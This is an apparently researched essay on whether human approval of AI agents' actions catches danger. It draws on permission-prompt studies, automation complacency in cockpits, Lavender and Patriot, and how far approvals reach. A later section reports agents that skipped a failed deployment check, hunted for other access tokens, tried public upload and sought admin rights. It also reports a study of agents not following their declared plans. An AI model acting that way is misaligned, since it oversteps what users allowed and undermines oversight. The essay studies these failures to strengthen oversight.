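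The meaning of a rejection is much less certain. The testers rejected the dangerous command about 4.5 times as often as ordinary users reject a prompt, which would make a rejection fairly informative. But if the testers also rejected 10% of harmless prompts, they were only 1.4 times as likely to reject the dangerous command as a harmless one.

### Would people do better on their own code?

One objection is that the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Someone who sees the name of their own production database in a command has a reason to stop and a better chance of recognizing what could be lost. Anthropic's chart labels the testers "paid developers," so most could presumably read a shell command, but they didn't know the project as its owner would. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

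Because each person saw only one planted command, the study also can't show whether some testers read prompts more consistently than others. With 1,053 answers, the average is accurate to about two percentage points, but it would be the same if one tester in seven read every prompt or if every tester read about one prompt in seven. The difference matters to an employer, who would need to choose approvers carefully in the first case and send them fewer prompts in the second.

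A low detection rate also doesn't explain why people missed the command. Some may never have looked at it, while others may have looked and not understood it, which is the problem of uninformed approval again. The decline in detection over the session is the best evidence for inattention, because a tester who doesn't know what a command does should be as likely to miss it at the fifth prompt as at the fifty-fifth. This evidence is still a little shaky, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the swap at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

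Dangerous actions in everyday work are also less obvious than a planted command. The agent that tried to delete shared branches was doing roughly what the user had asked. A dangerous step that grows out of the task is probably harder to notice than one unrelated to it, so the miss rate in ordinary work could be even higher. It could also be lower, if users who have followed the agent's work know what to expect next.

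There is less evidence from real work. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a production-level harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. These users were working on their own projects, and harmful actions still got past them. But the sample can't give a miss rate, because it doesn't count the harmful actions that users stopped.

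*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had allowed all actions to run without prompts, so nobody reviewed them. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. One user approved `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A more attentive user might have approved the script too, even though such cases look like rubber-stamping from the outside.

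### Approvers who could tell the difference

The calculation is cleaner when the same people judge both good and bad proposals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were required by the day's tasks, and seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was traveling.

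The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 94.1% of the required ones and 40.3% of the others. Their approval therefore multiplied the odds that an action was overreach by 0.43. The table lists this result alongside Anthropic's and those from Hossain and colleagues' experiment on four ways of displaying a request.

| Test | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Multiplier |
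|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 86.4% | 97% (ordinary users) | 0.89 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 97% (ordinary users) | 0.98 |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 40.3% | 94.1% | 0.43 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 |

The studies in the table tested people under different conditions, so their results don't rank the people tested. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were bad. In the display experiment, half were harmful. Participants in both studies had good reason to expect harmful actions, and neither study lasted long enough for anyone to answer 50 prompts. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many harmless ones, which is closer to what people see in a normal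 working day.

The average also hides large differences between actions. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post about the trip. Both count as overreach because nobody had asked for either. But calling the airport is helpful, and the participants who allowed it may have considered it and disagreed with the researcher's label, rather than missed the overreach.

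Stronger evidence comes from a separate group in Yan's study. These participants first said how they would want the assistant to handle particular actions, then wrote standing rules for the day, most of which told it to ask. During the day, 56 actions came up that a participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. Perhaps the details made some of the requests look more reasonable, or perhaps it is easier to click yes when the request is on the screen and the assistant is waiting. Either way, participants in every group reported feeling highly in control, so an approver's sense of control is poor evidence that the approvals carry information.

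### What developers say about their own habits

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. One developer interviewed for the study said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

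Yet 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention and the best argument against being alarmed by a high approval rate. A developer who approves a hundred file reads with little scrutiny and then studies the one deletion will approve nearly everything, but could still have a low miss rate.

This only works if a glance is enough to tell which prompts need careful reading. If a dangerous command looks routine, developers won't read it carefully. Anthropic's planted commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous, yet most testers approved them. So either a glance is less reliable than developers believe, or they glance less often than they say.

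In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review. 64% said they often do so for at least one kind. By kind, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, which fits the idea that people save their attention for riskier actions.

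Being careful in general seems to make little difference. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though they had suspected that heavy users both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action.

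These self-reports from volunteers measure effort, not mistakes, but they make it hard to blame rubber-stamping on a careless minority. The same person may review a code change line by line and then approve a shell command without reading it. Developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without looking closely. This may only reflect the kind of developer who reads diffs, but it does suggest that people check more when they have something concrete to check.

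### Why users reject so many plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but 3% of individual permission requests.

One reading is that people read plans carefully but skim permission prompts. A plan comes once, before work starts, and describes something the user cares about in language they can follow. A permission prompt interrupts the user and is often one line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that diffs and plans give the user the most information but accompany the rarest kinds of approval. The most common kind shows a raw command on a single line, which gives the user the least information. On this view, the 39% reflects real scrutiny, and designers should move more decisions to the plan.

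Alternatively, users may reject plans because they want something else. A plan is partly a design proposal, and a user may send it back over a choice of library or an unnecessary feature. Wu and colleagues' results on why developers interrupt a running agent are consistent with this explanation. The leading reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or was changing more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

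Both readings are probably right. A user who rejects a plan over a library has at least read it, so their approvals probably carry some information about the design, but they may carry none about safety. Suppose 5 plans in 100 contain a dangerous step, and users reject 39 of the 100 purely on taste. About 3 of the dangerous plans will be among the 61 they approve, which is still 5%. Even though these users reject many plans, their approval doesn't change the probability that a plan is dangerous, so the multiplier for danger is 1.

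So it matters which fault an approval is meant to catch. He et al. found that people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones, which supports the pessimistic view, although the participants were working on simulated errands and had no stake in the design. Researchers could test this directly by planting a dangerous step in some plans, as Anthropic did with prompts, and counting how many users send those plans back. Until someone does that, the 39% is weak evidence that plan approval catches danger.

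### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known accusation of rubber-stamping comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a report by Yuval Abraham on software called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender had marked people as suspected militants, and four said it had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men.

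The army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the software had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence, according to a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024). One source said officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. In a Guardian account reprinted by Ednews, an officer described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* adds that the officers knew Lavender misidentified people in roughly 10% of cases.

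Israel's military, the IDF, rejected this. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the result was not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The officers were describing what they did rather than the rules, so both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the rules. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

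The 20 seconds has since become a point of comparison. During the Iran war, Harding's *AI at war in Iran* quoted a RUSI analyst who expected American reviewers to take longer. But a short review does not prove rubber-stamping. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on average on each action, and their approvals still cut the odds of overreach by more than half. A long process can also be a poor one, as the school in Minab shows.

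Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, makes a related defense in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He finds the criticism of the 20 seconds "somewhat isolated from the broader targeting context," because checking Lavender's output is one step among several. As he understands the process, a more senior intelligence officer vets the analyst's conclusion, and a separate group then decides whether and how to attack. He also says analysts can verify some targets, such as a rocket launcher, very quickly. Schmitt has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the software. He calls reports of people accepting its output without further assessment "especially troubling."

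However, his own distinction counts against a 20-second check here. He says that assessing a person who may be taking part in hostilities, but isn't fighting at the time, demands far more effort than assessing a rocket launcher. A launcher is visible in a photograph, but membership of an armed group has to be inferred from phone records, contacts and informants' reports, and nobody can weigh that sort of evidence in 20 seconds. The short check may have been harmless if an earlier or later reviewer weighed the evidence, but the additional steps added little if every reviewer relied on the software in the same way.

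The officers' account of what they checked is more damning than how long they took. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people and 10 are mistakes, one of whom is a woman. The 10% error rate comes from the reporting, and the other numbers are illustrative. An officer who checks only the target's sex removes one mistake and approves the other 99 names, nine of them wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%, which gives a multiplier of 0.9, almost the same as for Anthropic's testers. Spending five minutes on the same check would not have lowered the error rate further.

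The length of the queue doesn't seem to explain the pace either, at least in the account the Guardian published. That officer handled "dozens" of targets a day, and even 90 targets at 20 seconds each take only half an hour. If the army had told officers they could adopt the lists without looking further, the officers were approving targets as instructed, and a longer deadline would have changed nothing. The IDF could answer the charge with figures it presumably has on how often its analysts rejected names that turned out to be wrong and how often they rejected names that turned out to be right.

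## Automation complacency: why reliable systems go unchecked

The Israeli officers who used Lavender said they had permission not to look further. People also check too little, or stop checking, when they are supposed to check a machine, largely because it is nearly always right. This is called *automation complacency*, and it typically happens when other tasks compete for their attention.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines *automation bias* as over-relying on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. This can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an *omission error*), or to follow a recommendation that other available information would have shown to be wrong (a *commission error*).

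Suppose an agent asks to delete 14 branches from a shared server. A complacent user doesn't open the list because the agent's last 200 requests were fine. A user with automation bias opens it, sees colleagues' names and assumes the agent has information they lack. Either habit, if strong enough, leads to rubber-stamping. That term describes the approvals themselves, which can also have other causes.

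### When skipping a check makes sense

Checking a reliable system less can be reasonable. If an agent makes one harmful mistake in every 1,000 actions and a user needs 20 seconds to check each action properly, the user spends about five and a half hours checking for each mistake they catch, even if they miss none. That time is wasted if a mistake takes ten minutes to repair, but well spent if a mistake would set a colleague's work back a week.

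If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, the user must spend more than 55 hours checking to catch each error, so checking everything is no longer justified even to prevent the loss of a week's work. The user should then check only the actions that could do the most damage. Complacency means checking less than the possible loss justifies, so a low rate of checking doesn't prove it. Experiments can come closer to proving it, because the experimenter knows which failures people should have caught.

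### Steady automation and a second task

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

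After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied. Some of them had a routine that was constantly poor, so people seem to relax around steady automation even when it performs badly. When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

A developer who runs several coding agents at once to avoid waiting creates the conditions in which Parasuraman and colleagues' participants stopped noticing failures.

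### An aid that people knew was fallible

People can rely too much on a machine even when they know it makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulation. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

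The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other occasions the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, and students followed the wrong advice an average of 3.92 times. Students who had the aid underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility missed more events and followed wrong advice more often.

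Even so, the aid raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. People using it gave roughly 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Removing it would therefore have produced more errors, though of a different kind. For a coding agent, the comparison also depends on how bad each error is, since one deleted server branch may matter more than a dozen typing mistakes.

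Skitka tested whether a second person would act as a safeguard by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs did no better. Both members of each pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but the co-pilots also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Telling students that they must verify the aid's advice didn't help either, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message.

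Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced only their commission errors. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary instructions, but missed just as many unannounced events.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both experts and beginners when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In Skitka's study, training cut one kind of error by about a third, but the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong advice. The two results may be consistent, since training can reduce automation bias without preventing it.

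### Do the same patterns appear with AI agents?

Recent experiments on approving agents' actions fit the earlier findings, although they don't isolate complacency. Anthropic's testers, who also had coding work to do, approved a far larger share of bad requests than the participants in Yan's study and in Hossain and colleagues' display experiment, who had little to do except judge requests. The coding work and the rarity of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test may explain part of the gap.

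A cleaner experiment would copy the 1993 design. Participants would do their own work while an agent ran alongside. The agent's reliability would stay constant for some participants and vary for others, and the researchers would count the failures each group caught.

Agents may be harder to monitor than the simulator's routine because their reliability can drop without any sign. Tan and colleagues call this "silent reliability degradation." Operators have to infer the drop from a few scattered errors while they continue with their own task. For example, an agent that has respected a boundary all morning may lose that boundary from its context when the software condenses the conversation. The user's earlier experience is then a poor guide to how the agent will handle the next request.

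### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

We might expect airline pilots to do better than students, because they are trained professionals with written duties to check each other. The NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) examined what pilots do on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot himself, watched 60 flights from the cockpit's spare seat, at three airlines and in six types of aircraft, and tried to record every deviation from the airline's procedures, however minor.

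He recorded 899 of these deviations: 391 in monitoring, 314 in the primary work of operating the aircraft and 194 in using checklists. Flights averaged 15 deviations each, with a range of one to 38. Someone, usually the other pilot, caught and corrected only 18% of them. That rate varied widely with the kind of deviation.

| Deviation | Observed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required verification | 113 | 1 |
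| Made a required callout late or not at all | 211 | 12 |
| Used the checklist to make settings instead of to recheck them | 48 | 1 |
| Set a system or control wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Made an error on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
| Coordinated poorly with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |

The top row shows that pilots left out a check 113 times and somebody corrected the omission once. In the other 112 cases, the setting wasn't necessarily wrong. On one flight, the first officer set a new altitude and called it out, but the captain was distracted by conversation and never verified it. The altitude was right, so nothing happened. Dismukes and Berman argue that because skipped checks usually end this way, pilots may not realize that their habits are slipping.

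*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a first officer who transposed two digits of a heading just before takeoff, while the captain was steering onto the runway. The captain didn't verify the heading, and Berman had to point out the error from the spare seat. Another captain entered a direct route and executed it without waiting for the first officer to confirm it. The crew of Flight 965 skipped the same confirmation near Cali.

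The clearest sign of complacency is that crews omitted a callout, or made it only after an automatic chime, about a third of the time. The callout is due 1,000 feet before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude, at about the same moment the chime sounds. The chime is very reliable, but it may not sound if the crew have set up the automation wrongly, which is one of the mistakes the callout should help them catch.

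Captains monitoring a first officer caught 27.9% of the other pilot's deviations, while first officers monitoring a captain caught 12.1%. Berman couldn't tell from his seat whether the first officers had failed to notice or had chosen not to speak. In earlier simulator research that the NASA study cites, pilots most often stayed silent because the error seemed minor, and next most often because they hadn't noticed it. Pilots may therefore have noticed some of the 82% of deviations that nobody corrected, but stayed silent out of tact or a reasonable sense of priorities.

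The results also do not suggest that pilots are generally careless. One of the airlines had 197 checklist challenges and responses per flight. If that is typical, the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight would be about 1.6% of items. A pilot can get each item wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman put the rate of errors per opportunity at "probably well under one percent." On the 31 flights where they also looked at consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect and about 9% left the aircraft in an undesired state, such as at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly.

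A single observer can't establish exact rates. Berman relied partly on the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they had looked at something, and he knew some aircraft better than others. But even if he overcounted the trivial deviations, the pattern in the table is hard to dismiss. Crews caught most errors with conspicuous effects but almost never noticed a missing safeguard.

The missing safeguard can matter a great deal when something else is wrong. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurization control set to manual, probably left that way by maintenance staff. The crew missed the setting during preflight work and two checklists. They mistook the cabin altitude warning for a different alarm and lost consciousness. The plane flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people on board died.

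### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defense missile system. Its computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons on an operator's screen. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. A battery also wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

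The British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot misidentified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Britain's defence ministry linked the error to a failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" system, which answers coded signals from friendly forces. The Register (2004) reported that the ministry also described "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions," who lacked equipment that could have helped them recognize the aircraft.

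The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in the public summary of its official review that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also criticized the poor performance of identification systems and the inability to combine Patriot's radar data with information from other sensors.

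According to these findings, the division of authority was at least as much to blame as the operators' attention. If the crew were supposed to let the system choose, they were following the arrangement. Better monitoring might not have saved the Tornado, because the aircraft's identification system had failed and the operators had little else to compare with the icon on the screen. The Patriot case is therefore good evidence that relying on a machine's classification is dangerous, but only weak evidence that operators had grown complacent from watching the system succeed.

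According to MIT Technology Review, the board still judged Patriot a "substantial success" overall and credited it with destroying eight Iraqi missiles and perhaps a ninth. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets if the possible ninth missile is included. Like Skitka's aid, Patriot mostly worked well but introduced a serious new kind of error.

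People above the operators may have been complacent. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as writing that the problem behind the shootdowns was "not exactly a surprise" and that the board was puzzled why nobody had produced a robust fix. The people who buy and test the system have years to fix a known weakness in identification, which an operator can't do in the seconds available for a decision.

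### Making people look before they answer

Dismukes and Berman recommend slowing the check. One first officer they observed pointed at each switch while calling out its setting, which drew both pilots' eyes to the switch. On another flight, the first officer set up the climb in the flight management computer and paused before executing it so the captain could look. The crew then did the same for every later entry that needed executing. At some airlines, one pilot points to a new altitude and the other confirms it aloud.

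These techniques might help because people can look at a switch and see the position they expect. Dismukes and Berman note that a glance shorter than about 0.3 seconds is too brief to take the information in. They suggest pointing, but their study didn't measure whether it catches more errors. Reading aloud had mixed results in the simulator tests of data link messages.

An approval screen could borrow the idea by asking a question that users can answer only by looking at what they are approving. Before a deletion, for instance, it might ask how many of the branches belong to other people. This is more promising than "Are you sure?", which resembles the "Verify" message that made no difference to Skitka's students. But the questions would become tiresome, and users would soon find the quickest way to get the number without reading the names. They probably suit a few serious actions a week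 better than fifty actions a day.

### Varying the work

Giving users back some of the automated work is a better way to keep them attentive than varying an agent's reliability, which the 1993 experiment might suggest. Nobody should make a tool worse for that purpose. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy reported that participants caught more automation failures after doing the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes. A developer could similarly do one in every few branch cleanups without the agent, which would also refresh their memory of what the commands do.

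Removing the competing task is simpler. If people monitor well when they have nothing else to do, a developer can put off a risky approval until a natural break, then read the request with the other agents paused. This delays the approval, but an overnight delay rarely matters for deleting old branches.

### Holding people responsible

Studies of whether accountability reduces automation errors have had mixed results. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier study by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, but that may be because conscientious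 pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

An organization's incentives matter too. Dismukes and Berman warn airlines against telling pilots to follow a rule strictly while quietly expecting them to bend it to stay on schedule. A software company would send a similarly mixed message if it blamed developers for bad approvals but praised them for how many agents they kept running.

### Planting test items

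Pilots get immediate feedback when they land badly but almost none when they skip a check. Dismukes and Berman suggest that instructors provide this missing feedback in training by privately asking one pilot to make a deliberate error that the other should catch.

Airport security does something similar during real work. Screening software inserts false images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. This measures performance and also shows screeners apparent threats more often, which matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching artificial displays missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

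In later work, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep finding rare ones. People improved largely because they became more willing to report a target, which also means more false alarms. An agent's user would similarly block more harmless commands.

Anthropic's swapped prompt shows that planted tests are technically possible for coding agents. For these tests to reduce complacency, the software would also have to tell users immediately when they approve one. If one command in 1,000 is really dangerous and the software plants ten more per 1,000, users see a dangerous request about 11 times as often.

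The tests would also let an employer estimate the miss rate, which approval logs don't show, though a reliable estimate for one person would take a long time. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 200 is a test. After 40 working days they have seen 20 tests. If they caught 15, their estimated detection rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. A team of 50 would have seen 1,000 tests by then, enough to bring the team's margin below three points.

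Users may learn to recognize planted tests without getting better at spotting real dangers, especially if every test is an obvious command to wipe a disk. More useful tests would look like a routine cleanup that reaches the shared server. Users might also start to assume that any alarming request is a drill, so the software should count approving a test as a miss even when the user says they knew it was a test.

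## Scope: how far an approval reaches

The *scope* of an approval is the set of actions it covers. In a planted test, the scope is the one command shown on the screen, so there is a clear right answer. Most approvals cover more than that. For example, a user who approves a plan or clicks "don't ask again" agrees to actions the agent will specify later. If the scope is vague, an attentive user can approve a sensible proposal and still get a result they would have refused.

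Scope has at least five dimensions. The *target* is what the action affects, and the *method* is how the agent carries it out. *Time* covers when the approval starts and ends. *Resources* are the accounts, passwords, money and computing power the agent may use. *Side effects* are whatever else the action may change.

### One sentence, five gaps

Suppose an agent working for an online shop writes a plan that includes the step "Remove inactive customer accounts to speed up the database," and the user approves it. The table compares what the user might have meant with other actions that fit the same sentence.

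| Dimension | What the user pictured | What the sentence also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Accounts unused for five years | Accounts with no purchase this year |
| Method | Moving them to an archive | Deleting them permanently |
| Time | Tonight, when few people are shopping | Right now, and again next month |
| Resources | The agent's own limited login | An administrator password the agent finds in a file |
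| Side effects | None | Lost order histories and an email to every affected customer |

A tighter version might read: "At 2 a.m., move the 3,100 accounts on the attached list to the archive, using the cleanup login. Send no emails. Stop if anyone on the list has logged in since Monday." Few people would write every step of a plan this way, and steps that are easy to undo don't need it.

Anthropic lists incidents in which its agents went beyond what users had asked for. After a deployment failed a preliminary check, one agent retried with an option that skips the check. Another met a login error and began searching through files for other access tokens. A third failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A fourth was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control.

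Three of these four incidents began when the agent's original approach failed. Plans tend to describe what happens if each step works, which leaves the agent to choose the fallback alone. Adding one line on what the agent may try after a failure and when it must stop and ask could close much of this gap.

### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

Even a precise plan limits an agent only if the agent follows it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do, and calls a mismatch between a declared plan and its execution the *plan declaration–execution gap*.

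Three language models worked on four standard sets of tasks: household chores in a text simulation, bugs in real software, and two collections of website tasks. Each model worked in three ways. In the first, it acted one step at a time without declaring a plan. In the second, it wrote a plan, then acted one step at a time with that plan supplied as text, much as a coding agent might after a user approves its plan. In the third, it chose one of four kinds of plan, and separate software controlled the execution according to that choice.

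For the second arrangement, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the declared steps in order. Agents did so in only 12% to 45% of runs on the chores, the software bugs and one of the website collections, depending on the model and the tasks, and in 42% to 68% of runs on the other website collection. Agents followed longer plans less often. On the chores, they kept to plans of four or five steps in about 37% to 50% of runs, to plans of six or seven steps in 5% to 21%, and to longer plans almost never.

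These percentages are rough. The program's verdicts agreed with one human annotator's at 0.31 and another's at 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators agreed with each other at only 0.35, so people also struggle to tell whether an agent has followed a plan written in prose.

The program also allowed extra actions between the planned steps, so an agent that completed every step in order but deleted something else along the way would have passed. The study shows that agents often skip or reorder the steps they declared, but it doesn't measure how often they take actions they didn't declare, which is usually the greater danger to someone who has approved a plan.

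Enforcing the plan's structure raised success rates by very different amounts. The table gives the results for one model, DeepSeek-V4, on the household chores. The last column describes what they would mean for a user who approved the plan in advance, which nobody did in the study.

| How the model carried out its plan | Tasks completed | What an advance approval would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Plan supplied as text, not enforced | 48% | Steps the agent may skip or reorder |
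| Fixed plan, no revisions | 56% | The whole plan |
| Plan revised after each step | 63% | Only the first version |
| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 84% | The subgoals, but not how workers reach them |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 92% | Every attempt, including the failures |

Oota and colleagues highlight the rise from 48% to 92%, but the 92% is for the best of the four kinds of plan, with several attempts allowed at each task. When the model had to choose the kind of plan itself, it completed 72% of tasks. Trying several plans does no harm in a simulated kitchen, but on a live database a bad first attempt may delete customer records.

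The fixed plan comes closest to "do exactly what I approved," and its results are mixed. DeepSeek-V4 scored about the same with a fixed plan as with an unenforced one on the software bugs (37% against 36%), but lower on one of the website collections (37% against 47%). Another model, Gemma 4, improved from 15% to 52% on the chores. An agent with a fixed plan can't adapt to what it finds along the way. But if the agent may revise the plan, each revision is a new proposal, and someone has to decide which revisions need a new approval.

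### Binding the action to the approval

Software can hold an agent to a structured record more easily than to a paragraph. Fatmi's system, Faramesh, turns each request into such a record before deciding on the request. The record includes who is acting, the system and object affected, the operation, its parameters and its blast radius, but not the agent's explanations.

The software then computes a *hash* of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes. An ordinary program, with no language model, checks the record against the current policy and the state of the system, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The token it issues works only for the record with that hash. If an agent has a token to delete the branch `old-login` and tries to delete `new-login`, the hashes don't match and the executing component refuses.

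The token also expires, and it carries the policy version and a fingerprint of the system's state, so a change to either can invalidate it. Fatmi reports that all 10,000 attempts to reuse a token for a different action failed, as did all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy. A million duplicate requests for one action never made it run twice. The whole decision typically took about two milliseconds.

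When a person approves an action the gate has referred to them, the approval becomes part of the recorded state, and the gate evaluates the action again before it can run. If someone tightened the policy while the request was waiting, the gate can still block the action. Strike crews do something similar when they look at an approved target again before attacking.

For the branch cleanup, the record could list all 14 branches and the latest commit on each. If a colleague added work to one of them after the user approved, the record would no longer match, and the user would get a new request. Git already supports a version of this check. A developer can name the commit they expect to find on the server, and the deletion fails if the branch points to a different one.

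The hard part is deciding which changes should void an approval. If every change on the server voids every approval, users will get so many repeat requests that they soon stop reading them. If too few changes count, old approvals will authorize actions that no longer make sense. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a framework that denies any consequential action nobody has declared in advance, and recalculates an agent's authority only when something relevant changes. Its evaluation covers unrelated changes and changes that should alter the agent's authority, but not relevant changes that should leave it the same.

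Faramesh also can't repair a vague request, as Fatmi acknowledges. If the agent misinterprets "inactive accounts" and lists 3,100 active customers, the gate will hold the agent to exactly that list. Fatmi's company ran its tests on a single computer. Fatmi reports that 0.07% of execution attempts in normal operation went through without a valid token, which seems to conflict with the claim that nothing can bypass the gate. Fatmi attributes these attempts to faults and malformed requests that the tests introduced deliberately.

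### Consent that covers something else

The second model in Claude Code's auto mode can interpret what a user probably meant, which Faramesh can't do. But it can also misread consent. According to Anthropic, in most of the missed dangerous actions it examined, the model found "approval-shaped evidence" and didn't check whether that evidence covered the action's consequences.

Sometimes the evidence of approval was a related but vaguer request, and sometimes it was the user's earlier approval of a similar action. But a user who lets an agent delete one branch hasn't agreed to let it delete a dozen others an hour later. The captain near Cali made much the same mistake when he took the controller's "Affirmative" as permission for a direct course that the controller did not have in mind.

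To prevent this, Anthropic already instructs the model to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions further but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The evidence for this diagnosis may be thin, however. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the model missed 17%, or about nine, and the company doesn't say how many of those misses it examined.

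*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests the ability to judge how far an approval reaches separately from the ability to spot danger. Each of its 50 scenarios has four versions that differ in what the user has authorized. The right answer can depend on which file a permission covers, how widely an update may spread or whether the agent may use a signature more than once. An automated reviewer that only recognizes risky operations would give the same answer for all four versions.

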